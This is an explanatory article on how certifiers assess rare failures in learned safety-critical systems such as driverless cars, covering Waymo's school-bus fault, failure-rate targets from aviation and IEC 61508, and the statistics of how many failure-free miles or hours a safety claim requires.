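# How regulators judge rare failures in AI systems, and why test statistics cannot settle the matter

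## Edge cases and the decision a certifier has to make

An edge case is a rare condition, or a rare combination of ordinary conditions, in which a system may behave wrongly. Edge cases matter most where a mistake can kill. In many such fields, a certification body (a public authority or an accredited organisation) decides whether anyone may use or sell the system. Software that learned its behaviour from examples now drives cars, assists pilots and reads medical scans. It can do well in every test its makers run and still fail in a rare condition, so assessors have to decide how far to rely on good test results.

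A driverless car meeting a stopped school bus is one such condition. In Atlanta in September 2025, a car run by Alphabet's Waymo stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, then drove around it while children were getting off. Waymo's system had driven more than 100 million miles by July of that year, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the notice that opened the US road-safety regulator's investigation. Waymo changed the software within two months. A year later, the regulator was still asking whether the change had worked, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

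An assessor may have a similar file for a new car, showing millions of miles without a serious failure and a pass in every scenario on the test list. The assessor can approve the car, refuse it, approve it for fewer roads or ask for more evidence. Approving a car with a hidden fault exposes people to that fault on every street where the fleet runs. Refusing a sound car also leads to deaths if the drivers it would have replaced crash more often. The file may look the same in either case. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, from the Norwegian assurance company DNV, points out that when a report shows no failures in a sample, ordinary testing may have missed the improbable regions where the worst failures occur.

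### The terms an assessor works with

A failure rate is the expected number of failures per unit of use. The unit may be an hour of flight, a mile of driving, a demand on an emergency shutdown system or a single output of a model that reads scans. Exposure is the amount of use in which a failure could have occurred, counted either overall or in one condition. A hypothetical car that has driven ten million miles might have met only a thousand stopped buses. Failure-free operation is a period of testing or use in which nobody observed a failure of the kind in question. Statistical validation means inferring the failure rate from a sample of tests or operation.

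Formal verification does not rely on a sample, because it proves mathematically that a model of the system has a stated property for every input in a stated set. The proof covers only that model and those inputs. For a self-driving car, the model may differ from the actual car, and the inputs may leave out some situations the car could encounter on the street.

The operational design domain, or ODD, is the stated set of conditions in which the makers designed the system to work, such as motorways by day in dry weather. Coverage is the share of those conditions, or of their combinations, that has been tested. A runtime monitor is a component that checks during use whether the system is still within its specified conditions or behaving safely. An unlisted condition is one that nobody has described in the specification or included in the tests. Coverage is measured only against listed conditions,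 so a test programme can reach 100 per cent without testing any unlisted ones.

All of this goes into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) describes the closely related "dependability case" and asks that its claims state which properties the system will have, what they assume about the system's surroundings, and how dependable each one is, preferably in numbers. It also offers a rule of thumb that checking the case should cost no more than a tenth of what it cost to build. The risk that remains after all protective measures is called the residual risk, and approving a system means judging that risk acceptable.

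### Two meanings of "edge case"

*Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the field and found no unified definition of "edge case" and no threshold for how rare one must be. It builds on a definition by the safety engineer Philip Koopman and colleagues, who describe an edge case as a situation that arises only occasionally, but often enough across a full fleet to need specific attention in the design. By this definition, rarity depends on the size of the fleet. Something that happens once in a million miles may never happen to a given driver, but it happens about twice a week at the two million miles a week that NHTSA reported for Waymo.

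BSI's *Connected and automated mobility* (2023) defines edge cases differently. It is the fifth version of the British standards body's vocabulary and has since been replaced by a sixth. In it, an edge case is a single parameter at a rare but plausible value, such as very thick fog, and a "corner case" is a rare combination of values. The wording is inconsistent, because the entry for corner cases describes a rare combination of values, while the note under edge cases describes a combination of rare values. Rahmani and colleagues' example of moderate rain, a bend, dense traffic and sudden braking fits only the first description, because each condition is ordinary on its own. So does a fault that the National Research Council reports from a car design, in which the air bags went off if the radio was on and the driver pressed the brake while a rear window was moving. Simulation tools revealed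 the fault before any car had to be recalled.

The definition of an edge case affects where people look for failures. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) treats edge cases as statistical outliers on the boundaries of the ODD. But when a Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin in January 2026, the weather was clear, the road dry and the light good, according to a preliminary account by the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator (*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*, 2026). A search confined to fog, darkness and ice would have missed those conditions. The broad definition is safer for an assessor because it includes both single extremes and odd combinations.

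### Verification and validation

Verification means checking whether a system meets its specification, and validation means checking whether it does what people need it to do in the world. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes the difference as building the system correctly versus building the right system.

Software that is dependable in one setting can fail in another. The guidance software of the Ariane 4 rocket worked dependably there, but engineers reused it on Ariane 5, where its assumptions about its surroundings no longer held, and the rocket was lost. According to the National Research Council, failures arise far more often from circumstances that the specification omits or handles wrongly than from coding errors, and these failures are often worse.

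The school-bus fault shows how hard it can be to tell a breach of the specification from a gap in it. By Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software was meant to keep the car stopped for a school bus with its signals on, and also to avoid obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. In certain circumstances, after stopping for a bus, the software assessed that the car might be in the bus's way and moved it to clear the road. Each rule is sensible, and the software could well have passed a test of either one alone. If Waymo had specified which rule took priority, the software violated its specification and verification should have caught the fault. If not, the software may have done exactly what the specification allowed, and only validation could have found the problem.

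### Three questions that need different evidence

"Is it safe enough?" contains at least three questions:

1. How often does the system fail overall?
2. Does it fail in one particular condition that somebody has named?
3. Are there dangerous conditions that nobody has listed?

A little arithmetic shows how they relate. Divide all driving into conditions that do not overlap. Let *p* be the number of times per mile that a condition arises, and *f* the chance that the system fails when it does. The overall failure rate is then the sum over all conditions:

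failure rate = *p*₁*f*₁ + *p*₂*f*₂ + *p*₃*f*₃ + …

The overall question is about the total, while the question about a named condition is about a single *f*. Unlisted conditions also have terms that belong in the sum, but nobody has written them down.

Suppose a car meets a stopped school bus once in 10,000 miles and wrongly passes one bus in 50. It then has one bus-related failure per 500,000 miles. In a district where stopped buses are five times as common, the same car with the same software would have one per 100,000 miles. A software failure rate therefore depends on both the program and how it is used, and a rate measured in one city may not hold in another.

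Suppose next that the car drives a million test miles in the original district. It meets about 100 buses, and the chance that it handles every one correctly is 0.98 to the power of 100, or about 13 per cent. So roughly one such test programme in eight would end with a clean record on buses even though the car passes one bus in 50. If the testers instead staged 200 encounters with a bus on a closed track, and the track were a fair copy of the street, the chance of missing the fault would drop below 2 per cent. Those 200 runs would take a few days, but the assessor would learn nothing from them about how the car handles fire engines.

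Long runs in ordinary use are the natural evidence for the overall failure rate. They also sample unlisted conditions, but only in proportion to how often those conditions occur. Staged tests, simulation and sometimes formal proof provide evidence about a listed condition. For unlisted conditions, the other evidence is indirect and comes from experts thinking through what could go wrong, programs that generate strange scenarios, and reports from the field. Any of these can lead to a condition being added to the list, but none can show that the list is complete.

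ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, makes a similar division. As Hodge and colleagues explain, it sorts scenarios by whether engineers know of them and whether they are safe. Verification focuses on the known unsafe scenarios, and validation on the unknown unsafe ones.

### Why design faults differ from wear

The three questions would be nearly the same if software behaved like steel. A cable that holds ten tonnes will hold nine, and if it holds ten at 20 degrees, it will hold about ten at 21. According to the National Research Council, this continuity of physical phenomena is why a few tests of a physical object support wide conclusions, while limited testing of software rarely can. Continuity also makes safety margins work. An engineer who has tested the cable at ten tonnes can rate it for two and not worry about small errors in the estimate.

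A program can behave very differently when its input changes only slightly. DNV describes regions that appear safe but contain hidden pockets of failure, where a small change in conditions separates a safe outcome from a crash. If a system succeeds with a bus at 40 metres and again at 30, that is decent evidence about 35, but it does not bound what happens there as two load tests would for a cable. Engineers can also leave a safety margin by loading a cable to only a fifth of its strength, but there is no obvious way to do the same with a program.

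Corrosion and fatigue also make cables fail at different times, so a second cable protects against the loss of the first. If two pumps, for example, each fail independently on one demand in a thousand, both fail together on one demand in a million. This calculation does not hold for a design fault, because every copy has it. Two computers that run the same program on the same input, from the same internal state, produce the same wrong answer.

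Waymo's recall report to NHTSA covers 3,067 vehicles and lists the defect as present in 100 per cent of them. The cause was a software change, not wear. Earlier software had the same rule about priority vehicles without the faulty behaviour, which appeared only with a release of 20 August 2025 that changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. The 100 million miles that Waymo had passed by July all came before that release, so they could not have revealed the fault.

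Separate teams can write separate versions of a program in the hope that their mistakes will differ. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli say the key assumption behind this approach is that the versions fail independently. They concluded that statistical methods cannot feasibly quantify the reliability of life-critical software, with or without such redundancy.

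### What learning from data adds

In conventional software, an engineer can take a requirement, such as remaining stationary while the stop arm is out, find the code that implements it and check that code. Much of software assurance rests on this process, called requirements tracing. A neural network has no line of code for the stop-arm rule, so an engineer cannot trace the requirement in the same way. The network's behaviour depends on a great many numerical weights, which training adjusted until the outputs fitted the examples.

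In a learned system, the training data serve as the specification. The National Academies point out that such a specification is always incomplete, because nobody can collect examples of every possible combination of inputs. Safety then depends on an assumption of smoothness, that an input lying between two training examples will get a response lying between theirs. That assumption holds for steel but often fails for learned systems. Researchers have made vision systems misread a picture by altering it slightly, and have fooled them in the real world with stickers. When the National Academies reported in 2025, the best systems on one well-established benchmark for this weakness had not got much beyond 70 per cent accuracy under attack. Chance will seldom reproduce these deliberate attacks, but they show that a correct answer on one image guarantees little about very similar images.

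Training lowers the average error, and the easiest way to do that is often to accept worse performance on rare cases in return for better performance on common ones. A system can also come to rely on a clue that happens to work in the examples. One that appeared to tell bears from dogs was relying on snow in the background. Such a system would score well on any test set drawn from the same photographs, but the score would be little guide to how well it recognizes a bear in summer. The National Academies describe a similar problem in medicine, where a model trained on patients at a university hospital is used in a rural one and cases that were rare in the training data become common.

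Other edge cases involve things that did not exist, or that nobody had photographed, when training ended. For example, new kinds of vehicle appear on roads well within the ODD. Ideally the system would detect that an object is unfamiliar and slow down. But a network trained to tell known objects apart learns only the features that task requires. If a new object differs from the known ones in some other way, the network may represent it as something familiar, without signalling any uncertainty.

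## Setting the failure rate that approval must cover

An assessor cannot judge whether the evidence for a system is good enough until someone decides how often the system may fail. Most fields have a customary figure. Each figure depends on what people chose to count and what they divided it by, so two figures that look alike can permit very different kinds or numbers of failures.

### Choosing the unit

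In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) choose the unit for measuring failure according to how a system is used. A rate per hour suits a computer that continuously controls something dangerous. A reactor's emergency shutdown system acts only when another system has gone wrong, so the natural measure is its probability of failure on demand. For flight controls, they suggest that a rate per flight may be more sensible than a rate per hour, because dangerous failures are most likely at take-off and landing. If nearly all the risk lies in those two phases, a per-hour figure makes a long-haul aircraft look safer than one making short flights with the same software.

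Medical software raises the same problem. Suppose that one scan in 200 shows a cancer and that a system misses one cancer in 20. It then misses a cancer only once in 4,000 outputs, but it fails 5 per cent of the patients who have the disease. The failure rate per output would fall if the hospital began scanning healthier people.

Sometimes an assessor has to convert one unit into another. As Butler and Finelli point out, regulators usually state requirements per hour or per mission, while the models that predict software reliability usually work per input. Let *p* be the chance of failure on one input, *K* the number of inputs per unit of time and *t* the length of the mission. The chance of getting through the whole mission without a failure is (1 − *p*) to the power *Kt*, which is very close to e to the power −*Ktp*. If the mission may fail with probability *P*, then

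*p* = −ln(1 − *P*) / *Kt*

When *P* is tiny, −ln(1 − *P*) is almost exactly *P*, so the allowed failure rate per input is roughly *P* divided by the number of inputs. Butler and Finelli take a failure probability of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion, over a 10-hour mission at 10 inputs a second. This gives 360,000 inputs and an allowance of about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ failures per input. Mistaking the mission limit for 10⁻⁹ per hour would make the allowance ten times too large, at 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ failures per input, because 10⁻⁹ over 10 hours is 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

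The formula assumes that *p* stays constant and that a single wrong output counts as a failure of the whole system, and neither assumption suits a car's vision software very well. An image classifier that is right 99.9 per cent of the time would, at ten images a second, be wrong about once every 100 seconds. A car that combines many images before acting may tolerate these errors. But successive images of an odd-looking bus are nearly identical, so errors are likely to come in runs. Multiplying the error rate per image by the number of images per hour therefore does not give the crash rate per hour.

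### Where aviation's one in a billion comes from

The best-known target comes from civil aviation. A catastrophic failure condition, one that would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft, should have an average probability of about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less. An appendix to *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, traces the figure to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. The British authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that 10 per cent of them came from the design of aircraft systems. It concluded that accidents from this cause should happen less than once in 10 million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. Checking that all the catastrophic conditions together stayed below that total proved laborious, so the authority assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 of them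 and gave each an equal share, or 10⁻⁹ per hour.

The target is therefore an estimated accident rate multiplied by a rough estimate and divided by an assumed count. An aircraft with 300 such failure conditions, each at its limit, would have three times the intended risk. The FAA keeps the target because aircraft designed under it and the rest of the agency's guidance have had an acceptable service record.

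Littlewood and Strigini defend the limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour by considering a whole fleet. At that rate, the chance of at least one such failure among 1,000 aircraft over 30 years is about 0.1, which implies roughly 100 million flight hours, or about nine hours a day for each aircraft. They find the requirement reasonable because the system is probably one of many critical systems on board. If all 100 assumed failure conditions occurred at their maximum allowed rates, the same fleet would average about ten catastrophic failures over its life.

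The FAA calls the required rarity "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects the condition to occur in the entire operational life of all aircraft of the type. For 1,000 aircraft, 10⁻⁹ fits that description fairly well, but for a fleet of 10,000, each used as much, the chance of at least one occurrence would be about 63 per cent.

Less severe conditions have looser limits of about 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for "hazardous" conditions, which may seriously injure or kill a small number of people, and about 10⁻⁵ for "major" ones. The regulation separately requires that no single failure lead to a catastrophe, and the FAA will not accept a calculated 10⁻⁹ on its own if experience shows that the condition can occur.

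### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs), with separate scales for systems that act only occasionally and for those that act often or continuously. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reproduce the bands:

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
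|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The two scales differ by a factor of 10,000. A year has 8,760 hours, close to that factor, so the scales describe roughly the same risk for a system that has to act about once a year, but very different risks for one that acts every day. If an emergency brake failed once in 10,000 demands and each car needed it once a day, it would fail about once in 27 years in one car, but about every ten days in a fleet of 1,000.

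Littlewood and Strigini would work out the level a system needs from what the larger installation requires. Suppose a plant's owners will tolerate one explosion in 20,000 years, and pressure rises dangerously once in ten years. The shutdown system can then fail on at most one demand in 2,000, which falls in the SIL 3 band. An error in either the tolerable accident rate or the demand rate changes this target by the same factor. For a new kind of AI system, the demand rate may be harder to estimate, because it depends on how often edge cases occur.

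### Targets for automated driving

The European Commission says in a footnote to Regulation 2022/1426 that a rate of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation "could be considered" for bringing fully automated vehicles to market. This figure is an example, not a legal limit. The manufacturer sets its own acceptance criteria and may use other measures, provided it can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services.

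The footnote's figure of 10⁻⁷ comes from current EU accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. The main text of the regulation also requires manufacturers to take account of "competently and carefully driven manual vehicles" where data exist. The Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) acknowledges in its guidance that the accident data do not reflect such driving. The totals include deaths caused by drunk and speeding drivers, so the figure is probably too lenient for the standard it illustrates. The JRC also suggests that tightening the criteria over time may be good practice.

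Concorde's certifiers also allowed a total of 10⁻⁷ per hour for systems-related accidents, but the car figure counts deaths rather than accidents. The fleets also differ. If 100,000 driverless taxis each ran for ten hours a day, they would log 365 million hours a year, and the footnote's rate would permit about 36 deaths annually. A rate per hour also allows slow vehicles more deaths per kilometre. A shuttle averaging 20 km/h could have five deaths per billion kilometres and still meet the target, while a motorway car averaging 100 km/h could have only one.

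The United Nations has chosen to judge automated driving systems against a human driver instead of a number. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's briefing, identifies the new texts as Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026) reports the draft's central principle, that the system must pose no unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver". According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the draft relies on a safety case and does not prescribe any single performance figure.

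That leaves open who this driver is. In May 2026 the United Kingdom proposed explanatory text under which manufacturers would explain how they determine and apply the standard, allowing for national differences. The proposal, recorded in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), accepts different methods, such as comparing the system with a reference driver or working from the behaviour expected of a good one. Two manufacturers could therefore meet the same requirement with different standards, and an assessor would have to judge whether each standard was suitable before judging the car against it.

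### What a single figure can hide

The word "careful" matters in the UN wording because the average for human drivers includes impaired and distracted people. Suppose, for illustration, that sober, attentive people drive 90 per cent of all miles and have one crash per million miles, while impaired or distracted people drive the rest and have ten crashes per million. The average is then 1.9. An automated car with 1.8 crashes per million miles would crash less often than the average driver but 80 per cent more often than an attentive one. Whether it would save lives depends on whose trips it replaces.

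Crash rates also vary by road. If people have 0.5 crashes per million miles on motorways and 3 in cities, and drive equally far on each, their average is 1.75. A car that has one crash per million miles and runs only on motorways looks much safer than people, yet it crashes twice as often as they do on the same roads. A fair comparison would use human crash rates from the same driving conditions, but the JRC warns that this is difficult. Crash data are hard to break down by the conditions in a particular ODD, different databases record severity differently, and the worst crashes are rare.

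A manufacturer can also meet a fatality target while its cars regularly breach one duty. In the earlier example, a car wrongly passes one stopped school bus in 50, which amounts to one breach per 500,000 miles. A fleet of these cars covering two million miles a week would commit four breaches a week. If one breach in 10,000 killed a child and the cars averaged 25 miles an hour (both figures are invented), the fleet would kill a child at a bus once in 5 billion miles. At that speed, the EU's indicative rate permits one death per 250 million miles, so the bus fault would use up only 5 per cent of the allowance.

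For a duty like this, the assessor needs a separate limit, which should be set per demand, such as a maximum number of wrong passes per thousand stopped buses. Aviation similarly limits individual failure conditions, but these limits depend on a list, and an unlisted condition has no limit of its own. An assessor could reserve part of the overall allowance for unlisted conditions, but the size of that share would be a guess. The separate results also cannot always be added together. The JRC describes combining the residual risks of all scenarios into one global figure, but cautions that simply adding them can lead to wrong conclusions because the remaining cases mostly arise in rare and unusual conditions.

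### Whether software should have a target at all

Littlewood and Strigini note that aviation's 10⁻⁹ requirement excludes software faults. They object that it is unreasonable to exempt software if engineers treat every other risk on an aircraft or in a plant numerically. The safety calculation for the whole system needs a figure for each part, so leaving out the computer's design faults has the same effect as entering zero for them. They think replacing the software with hardware would seldom help, since a circuit complex enough to do the same job would be just as hard to clear of design faults.

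Daniels and Tudor, two safety engineers, take the opposite view. They say an engineer who asks for the reliability of a piece of software should be told that it is either 1 or 0. Aviation's software standard, DO-178C, supports their view. It grades software by how rigorously the developers must work, and includes a warning that reaching a grade does not imply any failure rate. In its guidance, the FAA likewise accepts disciplined development as the way to limit design errors in systems too complex to test exhaustively.

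Their main complaint is that the usual statistical models assume a program has the same chance of success every time it runs. They imagine a program with a counter that can't go above 65,535, so it works 65,535 times and fails on the next run. Another program mishandles 29 February. If it had started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure by the end of 28 February 2020, then failed the next day.

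Butler and Finelli accept that software is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification, but they argue that it can still have an error rate. They reason that although the program is fixed, its inputs arrive in an unpredictable order, so its errors occur as if at random.

The leap-year program fits this account better than Daniels and Tudor allow. One failure in four years is about 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, some 30,000 times aviation's limit, so the program would fail a numerical target if anyone knew its true rate. The example does undermine estimating that rate from a failure-free run that contained no leap day. It also undermines the fleet arithmetic, because all 1,000 aircraft would fail on the same morning. These are serious objections to how people measure software reliability, but weaker objections to having a target. Littlewood and Strigini themselves hold that no existing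 method can confirm ultra-high targets for complex software.

The answer "1 or 0" is of little use for learned systems. Developers know that a network that reads scans or finds pedestrians will misread some images even after retraining. By the strict standard every such system is incorrect, so an assessor choosing between them needs to know how often each one fails and with what result. A target can also guide the design before testing starts. If the safety analysis sets a target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour for an image classifier, the engineers know they must change the design so that no life depends on the classifier alone.

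## Calculating how much failure-free operation is needed

Once there is a target, an assessor can calculate how many failure-free hours of operation would show that a system meets it. The calculation is short, but the strictest targets require billions of hours.

### The zero-failure bound

Let *r* be the failure rate and *t* the exposure. If we divide the exposure into *n* short steps, each step has a chance *rt*/*n* of containing a failure. The chance of getting through all of them without one is (1 − *rt*/*n*)ⁿ, which approaches e⁻ʳᵗ as the steps get shorter. A system that fails once in 1,000 hours on average therefore has a 37 per cent chance of running for 1,000 hours without a failure, and a 5 per cent chance of running for 3,000.

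After a clean run, the assessor knows *t* and wants a limit on *r*. The usual choice is the rate at which a clean run would have been a one-in-twenty fluke:

e⁻ʳᵗ = 0.05, so *rt* = ln 20 ≈ 3, and *t* ≈ 3/*r*

If a system runs for a time *t* without failing, we can say with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is no higher than 3/*t*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 99 per cent confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, and for 50 per cent it becomes 0.7. Carmakers sometimes settle for 50 per cent when they test components, according to Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the US research organisation RAND.

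Suppose a hospital wants software that misses no more than one cancer in 100. To show that the software meets this limit, the hospital must test it on about 300 confirmed cancers with none missed, which means 60,000 scans if one scan in 200 shows a cancer. A shutdown system that may fail once in 10,000 demands must handle 30,000 demands without a failure. Demonstrating the EU's indicative rate of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour takes 30 million hours without a death. Aviation's rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour takes 3 billion hours, or about 900 years of flying by 1,000 aircraft at nine hours a day.

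"95 per cent confidence" means that a system worse than the target would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of such a clean run. It does not mean that the system has a 95 per cent chance of meeting its target. Suppose 100 candidate systems are tested, of which one is flawless and 99 fail slightly more often than the target allows. About five of the 99 would pass by luck, so about five of the six systems that passed would miss the target.

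Good systems also often fail the test. A system that fails half as often as the target allows has only a 22 per cent chance of completing a run of length 3/*r* without a failure. Even one that fails a tenth as often as the target allows will fail the test about one time in four.

### Four assumptions behind the bound

The formula assumes that the failure rate is the same in every hour. When the rate varies, a failure-free run limits only the average rate over that run. For example, the four failure-free years of Daniels and Tudor's leap-year program support a bound of about 8.6 × 10⁻⁵ failures per hour. That bound is true of the program's long-run average, but it doesn't show how likely the program is to fail on 29 February.

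Littlewood and Strigini also require test cases that statistically match real operation, and they know of no way to convert reliability measured in one environment into a figure for another. For human drivers, for example, Waymo uses benchmarks of 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, so a safety record from one city could understate the crash rate in another by a factor of more than three.

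The software must stay the same throughout the run because, strictly, every change creates a new system with no operating history. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad repair can do unlimited harm, and that the only way to be confident a repair did no harm seems to be another long run.

Finally, someone must notice every failure. If testers catch only half of them, they need twice the exposure to support the same claim. A car hitting a wall is easy to notice, but doctors may not discover a cancer that the software missed until the patient falls ill years later.

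### Testing for aviation's targets

Butler and Finelli calculated the average wait for a single failure in an example system that may fail only once in about 10 billion hours. One copy would take 1,141,550 years. Ten copies tested in parallel would take 114,155 years, 100 would take 11,415, and 10,000 would still take 114. They doubted that testers could usually afford more than ten copies of such expensive equipment. Waiting for one failure is the most lenient form of the test and gives a very poor estimate of the failure rate. A failure-free run that met the 95 per cent standard would have to last three times as long, or about 342,000 years with ten copies.

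Some systems avoid this problem because they act rarely and a computer can test them quickly. Flight controls handle ten or more inputs a second, so each hour of flight contains tens of thousands of chances to fail. If a system received one input a day, and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected wait in Butler and Finelli's example would fall to 1.32 years, or to 16 days with one input a month. Butler and Finelli warn that slower systems usually do more work on each input, and that the tester must also check whether each answer is right. For software that reads scans, finding the right answer will probably take far longer than running the program.

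Developers usually test a program by running it until it fails, repairing the fault and running it again. Reliability growth models use the lengthening gaps between failures to predict how reliable the latest version is. This trend might indicate a very low failure rate long before anyone could measure one directly.

Butler and Finelli extrapolated from published data on six programs. In one of them, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. They fitted a line to the logarithms of these figures and extended it to the target of 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. By this estimate, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second. Across the six programs, the estimated time to find the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years, even on the generous assumption that the trend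 continued that far.

Testing finds the most frequent faults first, so reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose estimated mean time to failure rose from 289 to 1,054 units between its 40th and 130th failures. This was less than a fourfold improvement, but total testing had grown nearly twelvefold. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A tester will almost never meet any particular one of those faults, but a system with 5,000 of them would fail about once a year.

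### Starting from a belief

Littlewood and Strigini preferred a Bayesian calculation, which starts from a probability for each possible failure rate and revises it in the light of the test. Their version of complete ignorance gives every rate equal weight. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, the weight on a rate *r* becomes *t*₀ times e to the power −*rt*₀, so high rates lose most of theirs. Averaging the chance of surviving a further time *t* over all these rates gives a simple result:

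chance of surviving a further time *t* = *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000. Its chance of lasting another million is about one in a thousand. It has a 95 per cent chance of lasting another 53 hours.

Littlewood and Strigini concede that this starting point is unrealistic, because engineers always know something about what they have built. So they calculated what someone would have to believe beforehand to conclude, after 1,000 hours without failure, that a system had an even chance of running for a million hours without failing. In one of their examples, the person must already have put that chance at 45.8 per cent, so the test raised it by only about four percentage points.

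A good track record might justify such a belief. If a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and the assessor knew nothing about it at the start, the expected chance of success next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so ten successes give 92 per cent. But a success here means that an earlier product reached the required reliability, and when the required failure rate is very low, assessors usually haven't established that either.

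### The RAND mileage figures

Kalra and Paddock applied the same statistics to driverless cars. The US had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. By the zero-failure bound, driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

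That is the smallest of several figures in the report, and they answer different questions:

| What the driving should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
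| Rate lower than the human one, if the car is truly 20% better | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The estimates are large because precision depends on the number of failures, not directly on the number of miles. A tester needs to see about 96 failures to estimate a rate to within 20 per cent, and deaths are rare. Small improvements are even harder to show. If driverless cars were only 5 per cent better than people, demonstrating it would take 215 billion miles.

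The report's often-quoted figure of 5 billion miles refers to the same 20 per cent improvement as the 11 billion. A car that really was 20 per cent better would have only an even chance of passing the test at 5 billion miles, compared with an 80 per cent chance at 11 billion.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such estimates rely on the normal distribution, or bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This does not affect the figure of 275 million miles, which comes from an exact formula. It also has little effect on the estimates of 5 billion and 11 billion miles, since Kalra and Paddock would expect 43 and about 99 deaths over those distances. The objection matters more for a car that is much safer than human drivers. If its death rate were half the human rate, only about six deaths would be expected over the distance their formula gives, too few for the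 bell curve to fit well.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

When the RAND report came out, Google's fleet of 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, which grew out of that project, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. That is almost exactly the distance Kalra and Paddock had calculated was needed, so the number of fatal crashes in those miles now matters.

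To allow for failures, the assessor looks for the rate at which seeing so few of them would have been a one-in-twenty fluke. With no fatal crashes, the limit is 3.0 expected crashes, as before. With one it is 4.7, with two 6.3 and with three 7.8. Dividing by 271.3 million miles gives these rates:

| Fatal crashes | Observed rate per 100 million miles | 95% upper bound per 100 million miles | Miles needed to bring the bound down to 1.34 |
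|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.10 | 224 million |
| 1 | 0.37 | 1.75 | 354 million |
| 2 | 0.74 | 2.32 | 470 million |
| 3 | 1.11 | 2.86 | 579 million |

Waymo does not publish its number of fatal crashes. It reports 55 fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 94.82 per cent. These figures imply about 58 expected crashes and three actual ones, so at most three of the crashes Waymo counted were fatal. The true number of fatal crashes could be higher, because Waymo leaves a case out of this category until it has obtained the police report. The number is probably not zero. Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 Incident Tracker*, an unsigned website and a weak source, dates the first fatal collision involving a fully driverless car to January 2025, when a speeding car hit a stopped and empty Waymo. Waymo's comparison includes crashes regardless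 of who was at fault, so it should include this one.

The last column of the table uses the US rate for 2022, which *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives as 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles. The rate has stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014. Waymo's record would rule out a death rate above 1.34 only if it contained no fatal crashes. With one, two or three, Waymo's observed rate would be below the human figure, but its true rate could still be above it.

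The national rate is a poor match, though. It includes rural roads and motorways, while Waymo's comparison covers only city streets. It also counts deaths per mile, whereas Waymo counts how often its cars are involved in crashes. A collision between two cars that kills one person adds one death to the national figure but involves two vehicles. If fatal crashes involved 1.5 vehicles and killed one person on average (illustrative numbers), the equivalent human rate would be about 2.0 per 100 million miles. One fatal crash in Waymo's record would then be few enough, but two would not. Waymo advises against using national averages and has published local benchmarks for fatal crashes. It does not yet compare its own record with them because it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result.

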